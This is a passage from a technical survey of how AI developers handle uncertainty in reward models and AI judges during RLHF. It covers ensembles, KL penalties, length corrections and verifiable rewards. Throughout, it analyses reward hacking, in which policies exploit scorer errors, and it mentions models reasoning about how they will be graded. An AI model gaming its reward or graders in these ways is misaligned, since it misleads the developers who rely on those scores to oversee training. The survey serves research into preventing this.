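Other researchers have changed the reward model itself so that it outputs more than one number. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model a scoring layer that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. They trained it on answers with a numerical rating for each attribute. One version minimizes a loss that, for a rating R, predicted mean μ and standard deviation s, is

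log s + (R − μ)²/(2s²),

leaving out a constant. If half of the annotators rate a certain type of answer 2 and half rate it 4, this loss is lowest at μ = 3 and s = 1. The standard deviation is therefore an estimate of label noise.

Lou and colleagues' other version draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the rating. Averaged over the draws, that loss is (R − μ)² + s², where R is the rating and μ and s are the predicted mean and standard deviation. The loss is lowest when s is zero, however much the annotators disagree, so it does not reward accurate uncertainty estimates. This version still scored highest on RewardBench, which means a high benchmark score is not evidence that a model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Starting from one existing reward model, it scored 92.9, compared with 92.0 for a version that outputs single scores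 and 91.7 for the version that estimates noise properly. Starting from another, the scores were 89.9, 88.3 and 87.6. Lou and colleagues credit the gain to modeling preferences as distributions, but the random draws may instead have made training more robust.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) avoids assuming that the distribution is bell-shaped. Its reward model predicts 19 quantiles for each attribute, from the 5% quantile (the value that 5% of ratings fall below) to the 95% quantile. The training loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 5% quantile, it penalizes an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, which pulls the prediction down to the bottom of the range. The predicted distribution can have two peaks, as it should for an answer that some people like and others find offensive.

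The reward in Dorka's experiment is the average of −e^(−λr) over the predicted scores r, where λ sets the degree of caution. Suppose everyone would score answer A 0.5, while half would score answer B 0 and the other half would score it 1. Both average 0.5, but with λ = 2, A gets a reward of −0.37 and B gets −0.57. Hahami and colleagues derive the same exponential averaging for ensembles, where it applies to disagreement among models instead of people.

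Dorka trained one 8-billion-parameter policy with this cautious reward and another with the plain average. The cautious policy ended with higher predicted scores at the low end, from the 5% to the 25% quantile, and about the same average. The result is promising, but the same reward model both trained and graded the policies. It therefore shows that the policy learned to avoid answers with a low predicted tail, but doesn't show whether people would see fewer bad answers.

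Both designs mainly capture label noise. If an answer is unlike anything in the training data, the predicted spread is a guess and may be too narrow. Lou and colleagues therefore used an ensemble of three uncertainty-aware models to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They report that policies improved substantially more when training used only the rewards with low uncertainty.

A more recent design, from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026), puts both kinds of uncertainty in one model. It represents an answer by a set of random features and gives each feature a random weight. The randomness in the features represents noise in people's preferences, and the randomness in the weights represents the model's lack of knowledge. The design also pushes most features and weights toward zero, to discourage reliance on cues such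 as length. Duan and colleagues report that it substantially reduces overoptimization. However, it models uncertainty about weights only in the last layer, so it would probably miss an error that begins in the underlying language model.

### Reading a judge's score probabilities

A language model used as a judge provides a distribution over scores without special training, because it assigns a probability to each possible score before writing one. Developers usually take the most likely score and ignore the other probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 1. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 2.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason why a judge's scores contradict its own comparisons between answers, and recommends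 using the average.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that the average of a judge's score distribution represents its judgment better than the most likely score, and that a risk-averse adjustment often helps further. It also finds, as Anthropic had, that written reasoning makes the distribution much narrower. When judges scored answers one at a time on RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points with the average score but only 1.4 with the most likely one.

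Reasoning first can still be useful, because it can apparently improve a judge's verdict while making the probability attached to it less informative. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been trained as a judge compare pairs of answers, taking a majority vote over 32 samples. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 60.6% without reasoning and 75.2% with it.

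A judge can also state its uncertainty in words. In one set of experiments, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) prompts models including Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to give a range of scores for each answer. The method treats every score from a to b as equally likely, which gives a variance of (b − a)²/12. Ranges of 6 to 8 and 4 to 10 have the same midpoint, 7, but variances of 0.33 and 3. Policies trained to take this variance into account produce answers whose rewards vary less. The experiment takes the midpoint of each range as the true reward, so it doesn't test what happens when the whole range is wrong.

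### The probability of a top score in MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI uses score probabilities in the reward for MAI-Thinking-1. Its preference model is a language model that reads a prompt and k responses, then rates each response from 1 to 5. Microsoft found that showing the responses together makes their scores more comparable but adds noise to every score after the first, because the model writes each score after seeing the earlier ones.

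To avoid this noise, Microsoft runs the reward model k times for k responses, moving the first response to the end after each run. With three responses, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. Microsoft keeps only the first score from each run, so A's score comes from the first run, B's from the second and C's from the third. With four responses, this takes 16 readings, but Microsoft still keeps only one score per response, so the procedure doesn't measure how much that score would change if the other responses came in a different order.

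The reward model assigns a probability to each possible first score, and Microsoft uses the probability of a 5 as the reward. The table compares this with a cautious rule for two invented responses, the lower bound r − βu from *RewardUQ*. In this rule, r is the predicted score, u is its uncertainty (here the standard deviation) and β sets the degree of caution (here 1).

| | Response A | Response B |
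|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Probability of a 4 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mean score | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lower bound | 3.68 | 2.82 |
| Microsoft's reward | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The two responses have the same mean, but B's score is much less certain. The lower bound ranks A higher, while Microsoft's rule gives B ten times the reward. Microsoft's rule counts only the probability of the top score, so it makes no difference whether the remaining probability is on 4 or on 1. A response with a 40% chance of a 5 and a 60% chance of a 1 would get 0.40, although its mean is only 2.6. If the reward model were completely uncertain about an unfamiliar response and gave each of the five scores the same probability, the reward would be 0.20, four times what the reliably good response A gets.

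Microsoft found that the rule gave a more stable training signal than the alternatives it considered. If the probabilities are accurate, the reward is the share of annotators who would give the response top marks, which is a sensible target for a developer that wants excellent answers. Separate safety gates also catch some of the worst responses. But because the rule uses only the probability of top marks and ignores the rest of the distribution, it can favor the more uncertain of two responses, so it isn't a conservative allowance for the reward model's errors.

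### What averaging removes

Microsoft does average repeated judgments when it checks whether a response follows instructions. A language-model judge gives a yes or no on each requirement over several passes. If the judge would say yes 80% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.4 for a single verdict, 0.2 for an average of four, and 0.1 for an average of 16. The reward uses only the average, so a requirement on which the judge splits evenly earns half credit, with no further penalty for the disagreement.

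As with an ensemble, averaging a judge's scores over several passes reduces only the errors that vary between passes, and any bias common to every pass remains. Suppose a judge's scores are always 1 too high, apart from random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared error falls from 2 after one pass to 1.06 after 16, but never below 1. After 16 passes the average has a standard error of only 0.25, although it is typically off by about 1, so a developer who relied on agreement between passes would overestimate the score's accuracy.

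Developers can sometimes turn a bias into noise by varying whatever causes it. For instance, if a judge favors the first answer it reads, swapping the order reverses the bias, and averaging the two judgments can cancel it. Anthropic similarly chose at random from 16 written principles for each harmlessness comparison, which made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout. Swapping the order doesn't change a preference for long answers, so length bias needs a direct correction. Microsoft penalizes responses whose length falls outside a normal range for the prompt.

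Microsoft found that judges grading style on a 0–2 scale worked better than those with finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt, and were harder for the policy to exploit.

### DeepSeek's voting judges

DeepSeek used repeated judgments to train a released model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek-V3 itself, with voting, provided feedback on open-ended questions during alignment training. On the RewardBench benchmark, a majority vote over six judgments raised the model's score from 87.0 to 89.6. Reasoning questions improved most, from 84.3 to 89.2, while ordinary chat stayed at 96.9. A majority vote treats a 6–0 result the same as a 4–2 result, so it discards information about how much the judgments disagreed.

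*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at DeepSeek, describes a judge trained specifically to benefit from repeated sampling. For each question, the judge writes its own principles for a good answer, critiques the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for picking out the best response and −1 otherwise. To combine several judgments, they shuffled the responses each time and added up each response's scores.

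They also trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a set of principles and critiques is correct. When they use it, they add up only the half of the judgments that it rates highest. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks for a judge with 27 billion parameters.

| Judgments sampled | All scores added | Best half added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
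| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain from adding all the scores comes from the first eight judgments, as expected if adding them removes noise, since eight independent samples remove 87.5% of the noise variance and 32 remove 97%. Further sampling can't fix most of the remaining errors. Discarding bad judgments works slightly better than adding up all 32. Using only the judgment that the meta reward model rated best gave 71.5.

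Sampling a judge repeatedly also helps little if its judgments hardly vary. With eight samples, DeepSeek's model improved by 2.7 points, while a competing model improved by only 0.3. The competing model writes a critique, then produces its score with an ordinary scoring layer. Liu and colleagues attribute its small gain to the lack of variation in its scores.

Their method reduces error, but adding up the scores discards their spread. Four scores of 8 have the same total as three 10s and a 2. The meta reward model judges the quality of each critique and doesn't measure how much the critiques disagree. Mahan and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps some of this information. It sets an answer's reward to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of votes the answer wins against a reference answer. An answer that wins 31 of 32 votes gets a reward of 3.4, while one that wins 24 gets 1.1.

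Liu and colleagues suggest that their judge could be used in future for reinforcement learning of other models, so their paper is evidence only of a published method. DeepSeek, by contrast, states in its V3 report that it used the simpler voting technique.

### Discarding close or contradictory comparisons

DeepSeek used repeated judgments to choose training data for DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference, meaning average scores more than 1 apart (*DeepSeek-R1*).

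Choosing the order at random doesn't guarantee that a preference for the first answer cancels out. If each order is equally likely, the same answer comes first all four times for one pair in eight, and the orders balance exactly for only three in eight. Using each order twice would have been more reliable without requiring more judgments.

The filter also measures the strength of a preference more than the judge's consistency. Suppose verdicts run from −2 to 2. Verdicts of 2, 2, 2 and −1 average 1.25, so the filter keeps the pair even though one verdict contradicts the others. Four verdicts of 1 average exactly 1, so the filter removes that pair despite their agreement. The filter removes many doubtful labels, but it ignores the spread of the verdicts, and the reward model trained on the remaining pairs outputs a single score. Such a model may also be poorly prepared for reinforcement learning,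 where it has to rank answers from one policy that are often close in quality. DeepSeek still found that training for too long against its reward models could lead to reward hacking.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses disagreement between a judge's own verdicts directly in the reward. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and must choose a winner both times. If it chooses the same answer twice, that answer wins. Otherwise, the result is a tie. This protects the policy from a judge that favors whichever answer comes first. It doesn't protect against a judge that favors longer answers, because that judge will pick the longer one in both orders and the rule will treat the result as a reliable preference.

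## Limits on how far the reward is optimized

A developer who can't tell which reward scores are wrong can limit how far training optimizes all of them. The developer can penalize movement away from the starting policy, stop training early, give the reward model a smaller role, or correct a known bias such as a preference for long answers. These limits add little computation and don't require a second reward model, but they hold back good changes to the policy as well as bad ones.

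### What a KL penalty allows

With a KL penalty, the reward for response y to prompt x becomes

R(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, measured in nats. A response that has become 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start has drifted by one nat.

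For Llama 2, Meta set β to 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models. It also rescaled the rewards to unit variance, so one standard deviation of reward offsets the penalty for 100 nats of drift in the smaller models and 200 in the larger ones. Spread over 234 tokens, the average response length in Meta's preference data, 100 nats makes each token about 1.5 times as likely as under the starting policy, and 200 nats about 2.4 times.

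The KL penalty is a loose limit. Suppose the reward model overrates one strange response by ten standard deviations, and the starting policy gives that response a probability of e^−50, too low for it to turn up in ordinary sampling. A policy that always gave this response would have a KL divergence of 50 nats from the starting policy. At β = 0.01, the penalty would be 0.5, while the reward would rise by 10.

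Meta also stopped reinforcement learning early, after 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, using held-out prompts to decide when. At about 330 seconds per iteration for the largest model, even the longest run took less than two days. Meta found the penalty useful for stabilizing training and reducing reward hacking, but with β this small, stopping early probably did more to limit drift.

Values of β from different developers are hard to compare, because multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic used a β of 0.001 on unscaled scores. The divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was below 0.1. A score difference of 0.1 moves a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%, and Anthropic suggested that the penalty might be unnecessary.

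### Controlled evidence on penalties and stopping

Gao and colleagues measured what a penalty achieves by using a large reward model as the standard of true quality. In reinforcement learning, true quality followed

R = d(α − γ log d),

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence and γ reflects the cost of the scorer's errors. (They write β for γ, which is easy to confuse with the strength of the penalty.) Quality peaks at d = e^(α/γ − 1), and the whole gain has disappeared by the time d is 2.7 times as large. With best-of-n sampling, it disappears at twice the peak distance. They fitted the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

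Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. True quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made quality level off sooner, much as stopping early would have done. At any given distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score without raising true quality. They therefore used no penalty in their other experiments, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

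If the result holds generally, a penalty changes where on the curve training ends but doesn't raise the curve. Larger reward models did raise the curve, because γ fell as they grew. A larger policy made little difference to overoptimization. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Coste and colleagues later found that a small KL penalty was useful when combined with an ensemble. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites two theoretical papers from 2024 and 2025 in which limits on the policy fail to prevent reward hacking, and another from 2025 that proves a guarantee for one such limit. The guarantee suggests that the form of the limit matters as well as its strength.

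Developers have also changed what the penalty measures. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that used only reinforcement learning, for 10,400 steps, so its reference changed about 26 times. This kind of penalty slows the policy's movement away from where it started but doesn't limit how far it eventually goes. That was reasonable for R1-Zero because its rewards came from fixed rules, and a correct answer to a math problem is still correct however far the policy has moved.

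### Reward models trained on separate halves of the data

Anthropic's 2022 paper also includes a test for overoptimization that needs no new human labels. The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained reward models on each half. They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against a reward model from the first half and scored them with reward models from the second.

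The two scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. The policies had probably begun to exploit errors specific to the first model. Larger reward models were more robust, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results.

The gap between the two scores probably understates the overoptimization. Both halves come from the same labelers, so the two reward models could share errors, as members of an ensemble do. Anthropic calls the test inconclusive for this reason. Although the divergence is good evidence of overoptimization, continued agreement between the scores would be weak evidence against it.

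*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) describes a similar test with best-of-n sampling. The researchers trained two reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used one of them to choose among up to 256 answers. With standard reward models, the two models' scores diverged as the number of answers grew. The scores stayed much closer when a language model first rated each answer on a fixed set of features and training fitted only 14 coefficients for combining the ratings. A model with so few coefficients can learn little that is peculiar to its training sample. However, both feature-based models used ratings from the same language model, so they would share any errors in those ratings.

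### Using the reward model only to select data

A developer can avoid most of this pressure by not using the reward model in reinforcement learning. Meta used Llama 3's reward model only to filter responses, according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a survey of published training recipes.

Selecting among sampled responses protects against a strange response with a starting probability of e^−50, because the 30 or so responses that Meta sampled for each prompt would almost certainly not include it. Only responses that the policy already gives fairly often can be selected. The reward model can still rank these badly, for instance by always scoring the longest one highest.

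Repeated rounds weaken this protection. Each of Meta's six rounds has a divergence of about 2.4 nats. If the square roots of the divergences add up over repeated rounds, as Gao and colleagues assume, the total is about 88 nats, compared with about 15 if the divergences themselves add up. The higher total is close to a worst case, because it requires every round to push the policy in the same direction.

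Selection can also cause forgetting. Meta relied on it for the early versions of Llama 2, choosing responses only from the previous version, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions and reports that this helped considerably.

### Refreshing the reward model

Anthropic collected new comparisons through a procedure it calls iterated online RLHF. It trained the best policy it could, had people compare that policy's responses, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. The new data was most useful at the top of the score range, where the old reward model had few training examples and was poorly calibrated. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

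Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that refreshing the reward model between rounds adds γd log k to the final quality, where k is the number of rounds and d is the total distance they cover. At the distance where a single round would peak, five rounds would give about 2.6 times the gain of one. This is probably too optimistic, because the estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good for its policy as the first was for the starting policy, and the formula breaks down over short distances. The estimate also leaves α unchanged, so refreshing does nothing about ordinary random noise in the scores.

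Meta collected new comparisons for Llama 2 every week and checked its policies with a second reward model trained on public data. The two reward models' scores had not diverged, and Meta suggested that the regular updates might be why. This is encouraging, but, as in Anthropic's test, both reward models could have shared an error.

### Short exposure to learned rewards

Instead of refreshing a reward model, which takes time and money, DeepSeek limited how long its policy trained against one. The final reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1 used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

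The final stage still greatly improved scores on tests of general helpfulness, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, while most math and coding scores changed much less. Those gains may overstate the improvement users would notice, because DeepSeek had labeled the reward model's training data using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The policy therefore learned from a judge following much the same instructions as the one in the test.

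*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the order of training. Its eight-stage recipe, developed at Amazon, puts RLHF last to shorten the time spent optimizing against an easily exploited reward. Instruction-following training comes earlier, even though a language model judges it, because the policy was already close to following instructions well and so had less opportunity to exploit the judge.

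They released the checkpoint from iteration 29 of the RLHF stage. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, and scores on the other benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. During training they also tracked scores on held-out prompts, but the same reward model produced those scores. The held-out scores could therefore show whether the policy's gains carried over to new prompts, but not whether the policy was exploiting the reward model.

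### Length controls

Length is the bias developers most often correct directly. Microsoft AI found that rubrics for its AI judges tended to push MAI-Thinking-1 toward longer responses. Before training, its developers used quantiles to set a range of acceptable lengths for each type of prompt, then penalized responses outside that range. A range from the 5% to the 95% quantile, for example, would penalize only unusually short or long responses. The lower limit keeps the policy from earning reward with extremely short answers.

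Rufus-Air applies a linear length penalty to overlong responses only if their raw reward is positive. The penalty therefore depends on where zero falls, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves arbitrary. Chang and colleagues trained on prompts from a public dataset whose preferred responses averaged −4.2 under their reward model. An overlong response with that score would escape the penalty. The policy's responses probably scored higher, but a rule that compared each score with a typical score for the same prompt would avoid the problem.

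### Bias substitution

Correcting one bias can push training toward another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrate it with a length penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model for 600 steps, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
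|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty worked as intended on length, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate when it had to answer in its own words. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline.

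Their explanation is that qualifications make answers longer and reward models score confident answers higher, so dropping the qualifications improves both parts of the reward. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a small model may answer less accurately when it has fewer words to work toward an answer. Either way, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the training had worked.

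Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response, because the damage appears only in responses that the newly trained policy produces. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend optimizing a policy against the corrected reward, then measuring at least the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of its responses.

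They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but this average hid an overcorrection. When they compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favored shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

Microsoft's range should create less of this pressure than a penalty on every token, because shortening a response of normal length doesn't raise the reward. MAI-Thinking-1 also had a separate reward that penalized confident factual errors, which increased in the Llama experiment. Microsoft doesn't report an experiment that removes either one, so how well they work together is unknown.

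### Replacing the learned scorer

The most thorough way to avoid a reward model's errors is not to use one. A verifiable reward comes from a check such as comparing a math answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used only verifiable rewards and rules on format and language. The reasons given in *DeepSeek-R1* are that neural reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

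Verifiable rewards also allow much longer training than preference rewards do. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. DeepSeek used its preference rewards for only 400 steps.

Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) give a related reason in *Mellum 2*, the report on JetBrains's 12-billion-parameter coding model. They say that every prompt in their reinforcement learning data has an unambiguous programmatic check, so they never have to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal." Their roughly 260,000 prompts cover code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge.

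Even so, their system includes a language-model judge for free-form outputs. Using a judge removes the need to train a reward model, but the judge can still make mistakes that the model being trained learns to exploit. The system gives zero to a response that can't be scored, but reruns a check that fails because of a fault in the verification service. Rerunning those checks keeps some false zeros out of training, though it can't catch a test that runs normally and passes a faulty program.

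Microsoft AI found verifiable rewards less prone to reward hacking than learned ones, and also used them to offset biases in its judges. But its helpfulness and safety training relied on a preference model and AI judges, because there is no simple way to check tone, style and appropriate refusal. DeepSeek says a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. For such tasks, it used human annotation to create training examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

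Learned reward models therefore have a smaller role than they had in InstructGPT. Nathan Lambert, who hosts Interconnects, says that recent training recipes still include them, but no longer as the main target of reinforcement learning. This shift makes uncertainty estimates less important for mathematics and code, but not for open-ended tasks, where scores are least reliable.

### Uniform limits and measured uncertainty

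The table compares a KL penalty (β = 0.01) with a variance penalty (λ = 0.5) on four invented responses. A is an ordinary good response. The reward models disagree about B. C is good but very different from what the starting policy would have written. D is a bad response that every reward model overrates.

| Response | Mean score | Drift in nats | Standard deviation across models | Reward with KL penalty | Reward with variance penalty |
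|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 40 | 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.98 |
| B | 2.0 | 40 | 1.5 | 1.60 | 0.88 |
| C | 2.0 | 120 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.98 |
| D | 4.0 | 40 | 0.2 | 3.60 | 3.98 |

The KL penalty gives A and B the same reward although B's score is much less reliable, and it penalizes C for being unusual. The variance penalty handles all three better. Neither penalty stops D from earning the highest reward. Early stopping offers some protection against D, even if no reward model can detect the error, because it gives the policy less time to learn such responses. This is a good reason to keep a uniform limit even with an ensemble.

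A uniform limit is also hard to set when scores are more reliable for some prompts than for others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, at one stage, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Anthropic concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. Stopping earlier would have reduced the first problem but worsened the second. Anthropic partly solved this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

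A developer can vary the limit by type of prompt, without estimating the uncertainty of every response. Chang and colleagues left instruction-following and agentic prompts out of their RLHF stage because their reward model couldn't assess them reliably. A developer could also measure reliability with Anthropic's split test, and end training on each type of prompt once the two reward models' scores began to diverge. That would require only one extra reward model, but each would learn from half the data, and the scores wouldn't diverge over an error that both had learned, so training on it would continue.

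## What frontier developers do not disclose

Much of the evidence about released models comes from developers that publish detailed training reports, such as Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the strongest models, publish less about the rewards they use in training. Google and OpenAI describe these rewards in only a few sentences of their training accounts, which is too little to show whether either company allows for uncertainty in its reward scores.

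### Google's statements about Gemini

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers post-training in two paragraphs. Google says it concentrated on data quality in all three stages, which were supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling, and reinforcement learning. It also gave reinforcement learning more computation, with "a focus on verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards." The last term presumably refers to generative reward models.

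Google gives more detail in the passage on safety training, where it says the reward combines two scorers. A "Data Reward Model" learns from human preferences, and a "Critic", a prompted language model, grades responses against written rubrics. Developers can revise the Critic's rubrics without collecting new preference data.

Google doesn't give the rule for combining the two scores. Its description would fit a sum, a product or a gate, which can rank the same answers differently. The balance between safety and helpfulness shifted a good deal between versions. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash reduced policy violations in English text by 12.7% but lowered helpfulness by 13.2%, and Google says the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced violations by 8.2% and raised helpfulness by 13.6%. Readers can't tell how much of this improvement came from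 the scorers, the rule that combines them or the training data.

Neither passage mentions an ensemble, weight averaging or an estimate of uncertainty. However, an averaged reward model runs as one model, so "Data Reward Model" could refer to an average of several. This is a real possibility because Google had reported averaged reward models for Gemma 3 a few months earlier.

The first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), describes a process that relied more on people. Human raters compared candidate responses, and sometimes rated single ones, for qualities such as creativity, safety and factuality. Google trained reward models on this feedback and found that the feedback's value depended greatly on which prompts it chose and how it sampled the candidates. Reinforcement learning then "continually pushes the boundaries of the RM". Google says it kept improving the reward model with new evaluations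 and data, but not how often it collected new data or how it recognized that the reward model had failed. The report's plural "RMs" could mean several reward models working at once or successive versions of one.

### OpenAI's system cards and research

The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is three short paragraphs long. OpenAI says it uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason before they answer, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. It doesn't say what produces the reward. In the safety overview, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't describe the grading or the changes.

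OpenAI gives much more detail about results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tracks the frequency of "metagaming", its term for written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Better grading may have contributed to the drop in flags, but OpenAI also changed the pretraining data, so outsiders can't separate the two effects.

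The training section was already brief in OpenAI's card for o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, but it at least listed broad sources of data, such as the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. The card is quoted in the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a separate document about training data, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), because EU law requires one. Since the requirement concerns data, a developer can apparently meet it without explaining how it computes rewards.

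OpenAI disclosed the product rule for GPT-5 in a research paper, so its research is the more promising place to look, but research can also leave the production reward unspecified. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) is one example. It tested whether training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare would improve behavior more generally. The researchers mixed a small share of conversations designed to test these traits into what they call "standard RL data". The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. Training on health conversations alone also improved behavior in other domains.

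There is good evidence that the trait data helped in OpenAI's setup, but the company's blog post doesn't identify the scorer for the trait conversations or for the standard data. One trait is epistemic humility, which includes acknowledging uncertainty instead of overstating a conclusion. A scorer can reward that behavior without estimating its own reliability. The post describes a method but doesn't state that OpenAI trains its released models on this data.

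### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's detailed papers on preference modeling date from 2022 and 2023. They describe experimental AI assistants, so they are weak evidence about how the company trains its current Claude models. When outside researchers assessed the transparency of Claude 4 in 2025, Anthropic described much of the missing information as proprietary.

Meta has disclosed less over time. It explained Llama 2's two reward models and their threshold in detail, and reported averaging reward models for Llama 3. It then released Llama 4 without a technical report, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

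### What the Transparency Index measures

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for an adequate disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the decline may reflect changes in the test, because only nine indicators stayed the same and the list of companies changed. But of the nine companies included in both years, seven got lower scores in 2025. IBM had the highest score, 95. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

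Three indicators cover training methods: whether the developer discloses every stage of training, whether it describes the learning objective or the nature of the update at each stage, and whether it releases code for training and running the model. About half of the companies met the first two, fewer than in earlier years, and Meta was among those that no longer did. Only IBM met the third.

None of the 100 indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index is about reward models. A developer could probably satisfy the indicator on objectives by stating that it trains a reward model on human preferences and then trains the policy to score highly on it. It wouldn't have to say how many reward models it used or what it did when they disagreed. Reward models do appear in the scoring notes for energy, carbon and water use, which are included in Stanford CRFM's report on OpenAI. Under those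 notes, developers should make clear whether their totals include "training other models like reward models".

The overall score is also a poor guide to what a company discloses about rewards. Microsoft declined to take part in the 2025 Index, but about six months later it published a detailed account of the rewards for MAI-Thinking-1. Zhipu AI didn't respond to the invitation, yet its GLM-5 report explains why it combines three kinds of scorer.

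### The evidence by developer

The table gives the best grade of evidence for each method, with a year. Fixed guards are precautions that don't depend on measured uncertainty, such as KL penalties, gates, early stopping and regular collection of new comparisons. "Labels" means the developer used information about how strong or certain preferences were when preparing data or training the reward model, but not when rewarding the policy.

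| Developer | Prediction ensemble | Weight averaging | Separate safety scorer | Measured uncertainty | Fixed guards |
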